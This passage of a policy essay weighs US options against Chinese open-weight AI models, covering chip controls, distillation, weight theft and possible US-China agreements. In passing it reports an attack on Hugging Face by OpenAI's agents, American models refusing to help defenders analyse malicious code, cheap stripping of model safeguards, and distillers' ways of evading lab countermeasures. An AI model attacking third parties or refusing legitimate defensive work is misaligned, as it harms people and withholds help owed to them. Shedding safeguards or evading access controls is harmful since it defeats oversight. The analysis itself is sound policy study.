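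Supporters of restrictions reply that low-priced models can carry hidden risks. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies under financial pressure will always ignore security for a lower initial cost. The House committees add that state money keeps the Chinese developers' prices low, and that those prices may rise once customers depend on the models. The risk of a price increase is real for paid services and future models, but smaller for weights that a company has already downloaded for free, because the developer cannot charge more for them later.

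Open-source advocates say openness helps defenders. Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 is good evidence for this. When its staff investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, they first tried commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code. They then used a Chinese open-weight model, as Hall describes in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. A ban would have taken that option away from a company under attack. American developers could meet the same need by giving trusted defenders models with fewer refusals, but a defender in an emergency may not have time to apply.

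The industry is divided over restrictions, and commercial interest does not fully explain the split. Lawfare reports a claim that leading AI labs or their allies lobbied for a ban, which would remove a cheap competitor. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune that he did not support one (*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026). OpenAI and Google also signed an open letter against "premature restrictions on open models". Anthropic and Amazon are not among the 77 signatories listed in ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*.

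Chinese state media argue that Washington is trying to frighten companies because it knows a ban would fail. In the Global Times article *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI*, Gao and Huang (2026) quote a Chinese researcher who calls hard sanctions "technically unworkable, legally questionable and politically unprofitable". They also quote Dean Ball, who wrote in July that banning open source was unnecessary if every agency issued guidance that created fear, uncertainty and doubt.

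The charge has some substance, since Ball recommended exactly that and the November disclosure plan had a similar purpose. Uncertainty is also a poor way to reduce risk, because it deters companies with cautious lawyers, which are the most likely to test a model properly, and has no effect on attackers.

Gao and Huang go too far when they treat security research on Chinese models mainly as a political tactic. Z.ai's own model card reports a large increase in GLM-5.3's hacking ability, and tests by Anthropic and the American government had similar results. Beijing also does not consistently defend open access, since it blocks ChatGPT in mainland China.

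## The case for slowing followers: chips, copying and theft

Domestic restrictions on foreign models do not slow the companies that build them. Supporters of a fourth approach want to keep those companies further behind, so that rules on American labs provide more time. They would deny these companies advanced chips and the outputs and weights of leading models.

Some people think the leaders should be regulated only if followers are also slowed. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Anthropic and many China hawks expect AI that builds its own successors to be dangerous enough to justify speed limits on frontier development, but think America can safely adopt such limits only if China slows down too. Anthropic called for tighter export controls in July 2026 (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). These controls would also benefit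 Anthropic commercially by weakening its competitors.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times China's AI compute, more than its few months' lead in research. American labs that paused for five months could lose a five-month lead, but they would still have their chips when they started again. Parrack considers the objection that export controls might fail during the slowdown. A compute advantage may decide who leads in the long run, but the lag in months matters more for misuse, because having more chips doesn't protect a hospital from a model that somebody publishes this month.

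### How fewer chips lengthen the lag

An AI developer has to divide its chips among large training runs, experiments and serving customers. A large run needs thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Experiments are mostly smaller runs that researchers use to choose ideas for the next large one. A company with few chips can do less of all three, and serving a popular product leaves fewer chips for research.

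Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* describes leaked minutes of Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors. The minutes put DeepSeek's resources at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. If those chips match Nvidia's H200 and run at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they perform about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that rate, a training run the size of GLM-5's, at an estimated 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, would occupy all of them for ten days, and one the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶, would take two years.

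A company with a shortage on this scale can still train good models, but it cannot do the very largest training runs, and its researchers can test fewer ideas.

### The chip rules in late 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. It loosened the rules at the start of 2026 and tightened them at the end of the year. In January, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips. A seller must show that its exports will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. A seller's shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half of its shipments to American customers, so up to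 a third of the H200s sold in the two countries could go to China. The presumption of refusal still applies to more powerful chips.

In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the bureau reminded exporters in May that since 2023 they have also needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiaries abroad.

Chinese companies could still rent the American chips they were not allowed to buy. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the bureau decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, could buy the chips and rent them to a developer in Beijing.

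A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. American-owned customers in those countries are exempt.

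At the same 40 per cent of peak speed, 760 H200s would need about nine months for a training run the size of GLM-5's. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a developer can't easily combine several small rentals for a large training run. But the developer could spread work that doesn't need one big cluster, such as small experiments, across unconnected sites, each below the threshold.

Enforcement has been weak. On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian entities to its Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group cites reports that the department had earlier paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted its export-control bureau, and had delayed the listing for months. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says Liang reportedly told investors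 that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

### Whether the shortage holds followers back

The leaked minutes are the best-known evidence that the controls work. In them, Liang attributes all the differences between China and America in talent, models and applications to computing resources. Neither he nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes, and Bloomberg had not verified them when it published the report carried by Fortune (2026). But the same report says that DeepSeek suspended a new fundraising round partly because the leak frustrated Liang, which suggests that the minutes are at least partly genuine.

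Cheung and Wang report Liang as saying that China has only five per cent of America's computing power. In Zhang's narrower version, DeepSeek had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of the computing power of leading American companies. Zhang's version fits the national estimates better. Parrack's ratio of nine to one would put China at about 11 per cent of America's computing power. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, gives seven to one, or about 14 per cent.

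The strongest evidence against the chip controls is that Chinese companies built Kimi K3 and the GLM-5 models while the controls were in force. But Kimi K3 is a doubtful example. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, has alleged that its developer, Moonshot, had access to Nvidia GB300 chips, which it could not legally buy. If he is right, Kimi K3 is better evidence that enforcement was poor than that chips don't matter.

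Brookings notes that Chinese labs are also short of money. According to the minutes, DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if all of the $7.4 billion it had just raised went to computing. Lifting the controls would therefore narrow the gap but not close it.

Rhodium Group estimates that America's compute advantage in 2027 would double from six times to twelve if the government ended H200 sales to China and strictly enforced the controls on smuggling and remote access. A rough calculation suggests what that might be worth. Suppose that better algorithms and additional chips double a follower's effective computing power every d months. If the leader has G times as much, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

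lag = d × log₂ G.

If a sixfold gap produces a lag of five months, d is about 1.9 months. Doubling the gap would add another 1.9 months, for a total of nearly seven. In the earlier example with 1,000 software flaws, defenders who fix half of the remaining flaws every two months would have 88 left instead of 177.

This calculation treats computing power as the only cause of the lag. But a doubling every 1.9 months is a roughly seventyfold increase each year, faster than chips and algorithms alone are likely to provide. Followers are probably also learning from the leaders, and if so, a larger chip gap would add less than two months to the lag. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the lag could reach nine months and cites both export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

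### How Z.ai trained GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 shows a limit of chip controls. Z.ai says all the model's gains came from post-training on GLM-5.2's base model, so the company didn't need a new pretraining run, which the controls make difficult.

Post-training takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate good examples, which takes little computation. For a model that uses 40 billion parameters on each token, like GLM-5.2, training on ten billion tokens of examples would take

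6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁹) = 2.4 × 10²¹ operations.

That is less than a two-thousandth of GLM-5's original run, and 760 H200s could do it in a little over two hours.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks many times, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Hacking suits this method because a computer can check whether an attack worked. The model has to generate all those attempts, so reinforcement learning can take much more computation than imitation. Chip controls may have slowed Z.ai's reinforcement learning, and tighter controls a year earlier might have left it with a weaker base model to improve.

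Those controls can do little about GLM-5.2 now that its weights are public, because other developers can post-train it. Attackers can also use post-training to remove a model's refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China say that stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model costs only a few thousand dollars in computing.

### How distillation works

To copy a skill, a developer writes thousands of prompts that call for it, such as requests to repair faulty programs. It sends them to the leading model, keeps the answers that pass its checks, and fine-tunes its own model to produce similar ones. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are more valuable because the new model can learn the method as well as the result. The developer can also use the leading model to grade the new model's answers, and use the grades in reinforcement learning.

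Companies routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over using it to copy a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it. Lawfare reported that in February 2026 Anthropic said Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, no more than a busy programmer might produce, so a company checking accounts one at a time could easily miss the pattern. In April the White House accused China of running "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

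The most detailed accusation came in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that copying is the core of these companies' development strategy. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Z.ai had allegedly taken billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, shortly before GLM-5.3 appeared.

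The agencies also describe how the companies got access. Resellers known as "transfer stations" pass requests on to American services and hide where the requests came from. Teams of developers share premium subscriptions that their employers buy in bulk. When an American company blocks one route, software automatically switches to another, and the copiers test the quality of the answers to detect countermeasures.

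In their advisory, the agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after that period, and R1 had been public since January 2025. DeepSeek's later updates to V3 may explain the discrepancy, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution about the advisory's details.

### Countermeasures and China's defence

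American labs began protecting themselves before the advisory. OpenAI shows customers only a summary of its models' reasoning, which makes that reasoning harder to copy. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies whose majority owners are in China, wherever the companies are based. Transfer stations exist largely to get around rules like this.

The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits and for subscriptions with far more use than one person could need. They want labs, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see, since each sees only part of the activity. The White House also plans to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International. A more aggressive recommendation is to subtly alter the answers given to suspected copiers to make those answers less useful as training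 data. This could harm honest customers suspected by mistake, because they would have no way of knowing that their answers were worse.

Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials, in talks in July, had defended distillation as a standard technique. It is standard, and DeepSeek openly lets others train on R1's outputs, but Anthropic's complaint was about fake accounts and broken terms of use.

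### How much of the catch-up copying explains

An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The House committees' view is closer to the official's. They find that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

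Kimi K3's uneven abilities support the accusation. It did well on general tests but scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures progress towards attacks on the Chrome browser, against 76 per cent for the leading American models. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained it mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge and programming. Those answers would have contained little advanced help with hacking, because Anthropic's filters block requests for it. The British and American institutes that ran the test had switched these filters off in the American models, so they measured abilities that a copier could hardly have acquired through those answers.

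Other results are harder to explain by copying. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) compared Z.ai's GLM-5.1 with Claude Opus 4.6, from which Z.ai allegedly distilled it. The test used ten scenarios based on unpublished security flaws, so neither developer could have trained for them. GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6 but lost to two newer American models. Ten scenarios are a small sample, but a model that had only imitated Opus would be unlikely to surpass it.

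GLM-5.3 is a stronger case because it came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks, and Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview to the public. Z.ai may have copied programming skill from models sold to the public and then developed the hacking ability through its own reinforcement learning. If so, copying gave Z.ai a better starting point, but stopping the copying would not have been enough to prevent GLM-5.3 from gaining that ability.

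### What withholding a model does to followers

If followers learn from released models, limits on a leader's releases slow the followers too. The critics overlook this when they assume that rules on the leader don't affect the followers' timetable.

Suppose that a leader holds a model back for W months. A follower needs c months to copy the model once it is on sale, or r months from its first appearance to reach the same level without copying it. The lead time is then the smaller of

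W + c and r.

If c is two months and r is five, selling the model at once gives defenders two months. Each month of withholding adds another, up to a total of five. Withholding the model for more than three months gives them no extra time, because the follower will match it on its own by month five.

For exploit-building, r seems to have been less than five months, the time between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. It might have been longer if Z.ai had been unable to learn from other strong American models in the meantime. One company's restraint therefore does little to prevent copying, since followers can copy any leader that is still selling its models. This is a reason to prefer a rule that binds all the leaders over a voluntary decision by one.

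A leader can also sell a model widely but filter out its most dangerous answers. Filtering costs far less revenue than withholding the model, and Kimi K3's weakness in hacking suggests it can work against a follower that relies on copying. It works less well against a follower that can train the missing skill itself, as Z.ai apparently did.

### Theft and the export of weights

Stealing the weights would give a follower the leader's whole model at once, without the cost of training it or the months it takes to copy it. A first-instance rule is well suited to protecting weights, because a regulator knows whose security to inspect while only the leader has them. The EU already requires developers to protect the weights of models with systemic risk, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they secure unreleased weights.

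The size of model weights helps protect them from theft. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes when compressed, so a thief would need about three hours to send them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the company limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take 13 days, giving its security staff much more time to notice. Anthropic began using such limits in 2025. They don't help against an insider who can switch them off or carry the data out on a drive.

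A company can also send weights abroad openly, for example to a data centre it uses in another country. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control such exports with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. The rule introduced a worldwide licensing system for chips and a licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

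The diffusion rule exempted published model weights. American export controls generally do not cover information that is already public, and requiring a licence for a file that anyone can download would achieve little. Officials also judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks at the time, when the best open models were behind the best closed ones. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one. A Chinese company could therefore have loosened the controls on American labs by publishing a strong enough model.

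The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. It formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026, in the same document that restricted rented servers. Morrison Foerster notes that the export category for model weights disappeared too. The government has tightened its control of the chips used to train models while giving up its specific control of the finished weights. It can still act against particular models, as it did in June 2026 with an export-control order that took two Anthropic models offline.

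### Self-reliance and open publication

Opponents of chip controls argue that the controls strengthen China's chip industry. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said that tighter controls would speed up China's path to self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American hardware. The leaked minutes offer some support for this view. According to ChinaTalk, Huawei allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, and Liang said he was buying from Huawei mainly to support a domestic hardware industry. He reportedly considered Huawei's latest system comparable to Nvidia's in performance and price, and thought the main limit was how many Huawei could produce.

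Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing seeks self-reliance whatever Washington does, so selling China more chips would help Chinese labs now without ending that effort. They can also point out that America's limits on chipmaking equipment help keep Huawei's production low.

Rhodium Group compares strict controls with a more commercial policy that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. The table shows its estimates of how many times more computing power America would have than Chinese companies in 2030.

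| American policy | Weak Chinese chip production | Strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Suppose Huang was right and strict controls turned weak Chinese production into strong production. America's advantage in 2030 would then be fivefold under either policy, but in 2027 it would have been much larger under strict controls. On these estimates, the growth in Chinese production could cancel the benefit of strict controls by 2030 but would not make them harmful before then. They could become harmful after 2030, because China would have a strong chip industry that it might not otherwise have built.

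The controls may also encourage Chinese companies to publish their models' weights, since they do so partly because they lack chips. ByteDance and Alibaba, which keep important models closed, have far more computing power than the start-ups that publish theirs. If a chip shortage delays a model by two months but also leads its developer to publish its weights, attackers may get the capability sooner than if the model had arrived earlier and stayed closed.

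Developers with more chips would still have other reasons to publish, such as foreign customers' distrust of Chinese servers. ChinaTalk finds that Liang seems to assume future AI systems will be open. DeepSeek would probably keep publishing even if it had all the chips it wanted. Alibaba might stop, since more chips would let it sell more paid access.

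## The case for shared international rules

Chip controls and measures against copying can delay a Chinese model, but only the Chinese government can forbid a Chinese company from publishing one. Supporters of a fifth approach conclude that a dangerous capability will stay scarce only if the same rules bind leaders and followers. They see rules on domestic labs as a first step, because a government that restrains its own companies can credibly ask other governments to do the same.

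Supporters of shared international rules accept the critics' main complaint. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who shares that complaint, asked Hall what alternative there was to letting capable models spread. Supporters would answer that the US and Chinese governments could agree to keep the most dangerous models unpublished.

### When both countries would hold back

Suppose the leading AI developers are in one country and the followers are in another, and each country has a model that could help attackers. Each can publish its model's weights or withhold them. Once either publishes, attackers everywhere have the capability, so a second publication adds no harm. In the first of three cases, misuse does 10 units of harm to each country, and a country gains 4 units of sales and influence by publishing alone, or 2 if both publish. The second case is the same, except that misuse does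 only 1 unit of harm to the followers' country. In the third, misuse again does 10 units of harm to each country, but the followers' country gains 12 units by publishing alone, or 6 if both publish.

The table gives the result for the leader's country first and the follower's second. The units are arbitrary.

| | Harm falls equally | Harm falls mainly on the leader's country | Follower gains market share |
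|---|---|---|---|
| Both withhold | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only the leader's country publishes | −6, −10 | −6, −1 | −6, −10 |
| Only the follower's country publishes | −10, −6 | −10, 3 | −10, 2 |
| Both publish | −8, −8 | −8, 1 | −8, −4 |

When harm falls equally, neither country wants to publish first, since that would change its payoff from 0 to −6. But a country that expects the other to publish does better by publishing too, because the harm will happen anyway and it can at least share the gain. The two governments therefore mainly need confidence that the other will withhold. A domestic law can provide that confidence, because if the leader's country binds itself to withhold, the follower's best response is to withhold too. This is the strongest version of the claim that domestic rules are a first step.

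The claim fails in the other two cases. When harm falls mainly on the leader's country, the follower gains by publishing regardless of what the leader does. A law that binds only the leader then leaves its country at −10 instead of −8. The leader could offer the follower something in return for withholding, such as trade concessions. The follower would accept an offer worth more than 3 to it, and the leader would still benefit if it gave up less than 8.

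When the follower gains market share, both countries publish, although both would be better off withholding. The follower's country might then accept an agreement to withhold that penalizes violations, and any penalty above 2 would remove the incentive to break it.

American labs complicate this because most of them sell access to their models and have little to gain from publishing weights. If the United States would withhold anyway, China can expect a payoff of 2 in the third case by being the only one to publish, so it has no reason to accept a penalty. The United States would have to offer China something in return for withholding in that case too.

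### Whether publishing is cheap for China

In July 2026, Cheung and Wang interviewed a senior engineer at Z.ai whose argument would put China in the second case. The engineer said that publishing the weights of today's largest models changes little for China's security, because most people lack the computing power to run them at a threatening scale, and the one actor that has enough, the United States, already has stronger models.

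The argument holds fairly well for a rival state, but criminals need much less computing power. If GLM-5.3 is the same size as GLM-5.2, a compressed copy takes up about 377 gigabytes and fits in the memory of three data-centre chips. At the illustrative rent used earlier, a gang could run it for about $9 an hour. The gang would not need thousands of copies, because it could reuse one working attack against every computer with the same flaw, including those in Chinese hospitals and banks.

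If hardly anyone can run these models at a dangerous scale, as the engineer argues, then publishing them does little harm in America or anywhere else, and there is not much to negotiate about. For hacking, China's position probably lies between the first two cases, because Chinese systems are exposed but an attacker can choose targets abroad.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The American and Chinese presidents met three times between May and November 2026. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They scheduled the next round of the dialogue for November, but the leaders did not reach a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Some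 experts still thought the steps were important because working groups could stop problems from escalating (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans more fully on 10 November, saying he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). According to the same article, Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

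The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to the Chinese account, Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). It is unclear whether officials also held the separate round of talks planned for November.

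None of the announced terms covers the publication of weights. Bessent came closest when he told CNBC that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, but his remedy was for American labs to stay ahead. The exchange on testing could still become useful, because two governments that measure models' hacking ability the same way could later agree on a level above which no developer publishes weights.

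### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), appears to favour wider access to AI. Twenty-nine countries founded it in Shanghai in July 2026. All belong to the Global South in the broad sense used by Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), whose examples include Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Russia. Xi promised to help poorer countries build skills and close the AI gap, and China plans to offer about 5,000 training places through regional forums. He also called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems to make AI more secure.

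Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China began building more than a decade ago, before Washington had offered an alternative. Unlike the bank, whose main resource was money, WAICO mainly offers access to models, and Chinese companies have already supplied much of that access by publishing weights. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries which adopt the models will naturally accept the technical standards that come with them.

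WAICO therefore deals with publication more directly than the talks with Washington do, but it promotes publication, while supporters of shared limits want to restrict it. A ban on publishing the strongest models would remove much of what China offers the members and invite the accusation that two rich AI powers were keeping the best technology to themselves. Stoica similarly worries about leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. Yet the organisation could help enforce a limit if Beijing wanted one, since it gives China a standing forum with countries that depend on Chinese models.

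### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China, in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), sets out four guardrails:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in;
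- developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays "out of the hands of bad actors".

The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The fourth guardrail comes closer than anything else in these efforts to limiting the publication of weights. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that developers should concentrate their models "in the hands of good actors", according to a transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). A company that publishes weights cannot choose who downloads them, so a strict reading would rule out publishing the weights of any model that is dangerous in the wrong hands. But Burnham did not mention weights,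 and China is unlikely to accept the strict reading while open models are central to its diplomacy. G20 declarations also need every member's consent and are not legally binding.

Britain has a growing interest in a stricter version of the rules. Burnham said organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He did not say which models the attackers had used, so the figure doesn't show how many attacks a limit on publication might have prevented.

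### What inspectors could check

An agreement to withhold dangerous models would need some way to catch cheating. Much depends on which promise a government has to check.

| Promise | What outsiders can check | What requires access to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Not to publish a dangerous model | Whether weights have appeared, and what the model can do | Who released them, if the developer blames a thief |
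| To limit or declare large training runs | Large data centres and their power use | What the chips were computing |
| To test models before release | Whether a published file is the one that testers examined | How thorough the tests were |
| To keep withheld weights secure | Leaks that become public | Copies, staff access and security |

Rules on publishing models are the easiest to check, because anyone can download a published model and test it. But inspectors find a breach when it is too late to reverse. Fear of being caught can still deter a government that cares about the consequences.

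Training runs are hard to monitor, especially small ones. An H200 chip draws up to 700 watts, so a cluster of 20,000 would need about 14 megawatts before cooling. Satellite images and electricity records could help find a site of that size. A cluster of 760 would draw about half a megawatt, roughly as much as a large office building, yet it could fine-tune a large model within hours. An agreement that limited only large training runs would probably have missed the post-training that made GLM-5.3 dangerous.

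Inspectors inside a data centre could check a developer's records of a training run. The developer could save copies of the weights at intervals during training, together with records of the data, and the inspectors could rerun a sample of the steps and compare the results. This would expose false records of a declared run but would not reveal a run at a site the inspectors did not know about.

When submitting a model for testing before release, a developer could give the testers a hash, a short code calculated from the file of weights. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash. Once the weights were published, anyone could recalculate the hash and confirm that the developer had released the model it submitted. The hash wouldn't show whether the testers had tried hard enough to bring out the model's dangerous abilities.

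Rules that require developers to withhold model weights are the hardest to verify. An inspector can examine a company's security but can't prove that no other copy of the weights exists. Inspectors are also a security risk, since someone with enough access to check the weights might be able to steal them. Neither Anthropic nor Z.ai would want to admit inspectors from the other's country.

Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the labs. If each country used its own experts and shared their findings, neither would have to let foreigners into its labs, but each would have to trust the other's experts. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party's leadership and can't easily contradict it. Access can be a problem in the West too. Byrne, who questioned Burnham at the committee, said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how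 the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

The International Atomic Energy Agency is a partial precedent, because China lets it inspect some civil nuclear facilities. Its inspectors can measure and seal a stock of uranium. AI model weights are harder to account for because a thief can copy them without removing anything.

### Why sceptics expect an agreement to fail

No court could make either government obey, and countries have left arms agreements that stopped suiting them. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when it wanted missile defences, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty before testing a nuclear weapon. The Chinese government could also leave an agreement if it gained more from publishing as its companies improved.

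The United States is also in a weak position to ask China to limit publication. If the credibility of such a request depends on domestic restraint, Washington has little to show, because it has not placed that limit on American companies. It could impose a binding limit, but that would meet the same domestic opposition that stricter state bills have met.

Third countries make the problem worse, since one publisher is enough. Suppose that ten countries could each produce a dangerous model, and that each independently had a 95 per cent chance of holding back for a year. The chance that all ten would hold back is

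0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

The number of such countries will probably grow. If costs halve every six and a half months, as Pilz and colleagues' figures for image recognition imply, a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $8 million in two years. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could therefore only postpone wide availability. The delay may be enough for defenders who use the time. The two governments could also try to bring in other countries as they became able to build such models.

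Distrust over chips is the most immediate obstacle to shared rules. The Commerce Department tightened its controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved afterwards (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new curbs to test the détente. Beijing could reasonably suspect that a safety agreement was another way to keep Chinese companies behind, especially if it banned publishing model weights but let American companies sell access to their models.

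Chip controls would also hinder inspections. To verify a limit on training runs, inspectors would have to count a developer's chips. If DeepSeek does have chips acquired in breach of American rules, an accurate count would expose its suppliers. China would probably refuse such inspections unless Washington promised not to use the results to enforce its export controls.

### Agreements on a single capability

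Some of these objections are weaker against a narrower agreement. One example is the promise on military decisions, which Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect. But that promise was easy to make, because neither country loses sales by keeping it and Bessent described no way to check that they do.

A limit on publishing one kind of dangerous model would require a greater sacrifice, but some Chinese scholars already support the idea. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by Huang Li for a national list of models that nobody may publish. The list would include models that could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, and models whose published parameters could be used to find flaws in computer systems.

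Biological weapons look like a better place to start than hacking. An epidemic can reach the country that published the model, so the situation is closer to the first case in the table, where each government mainly needs confidence in the other. With hacking, by contrast, attackers can choose their targets, and both governments want the capability for themselves.

A narrow limit can also reduce the follower's temptation. Suppose that in the third case the follower could remove the dangerous skill, publish the rest of the model and keep 11 of its 12 units of gain. It would then prefer the safer version, worth 11, to the dangerous one, worth 2 after the harm. Removing the skill is more realistic for biology than for hacking, which is closely tied to the programming skill that customers pay for. Testers would have to check what the model could do after further training, since someone might restore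 the skill that way.

If a ban proved impossible, the two governments could agree on a waiting period. A company whose model scored above a set level in a joint test would notify both governments, then wait two months before publishing it. Z.ai has already waited two weeks voluntarily. The wait would give defenders more time to fix flaws, and both governments could check the dates without entering a lab.

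The planned alert channel could carry these notices. But a government that learned of a capability early could use it to attack before defenders were ready, so software makers would need the same warning.

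## How far behind the followers are

Holding back a release, restricting chips and agreeing on a waiting period all gain more time when followers are further behind. Published estimates of the gap range from under two months to two years. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what people measure and which dates they count from.

### How to compute a lag

The usual method takes a follower's score on a test, finds the first leader's model that scored at least as well, and subtracts the release dates:

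lag = follower's release date − release date of the first leader model with an equal or higher score.

Raschka (2026) measured this lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that compares models over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3, on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release in December. By this measure, Chinese companies now determine how soon a capability becomes free to download.

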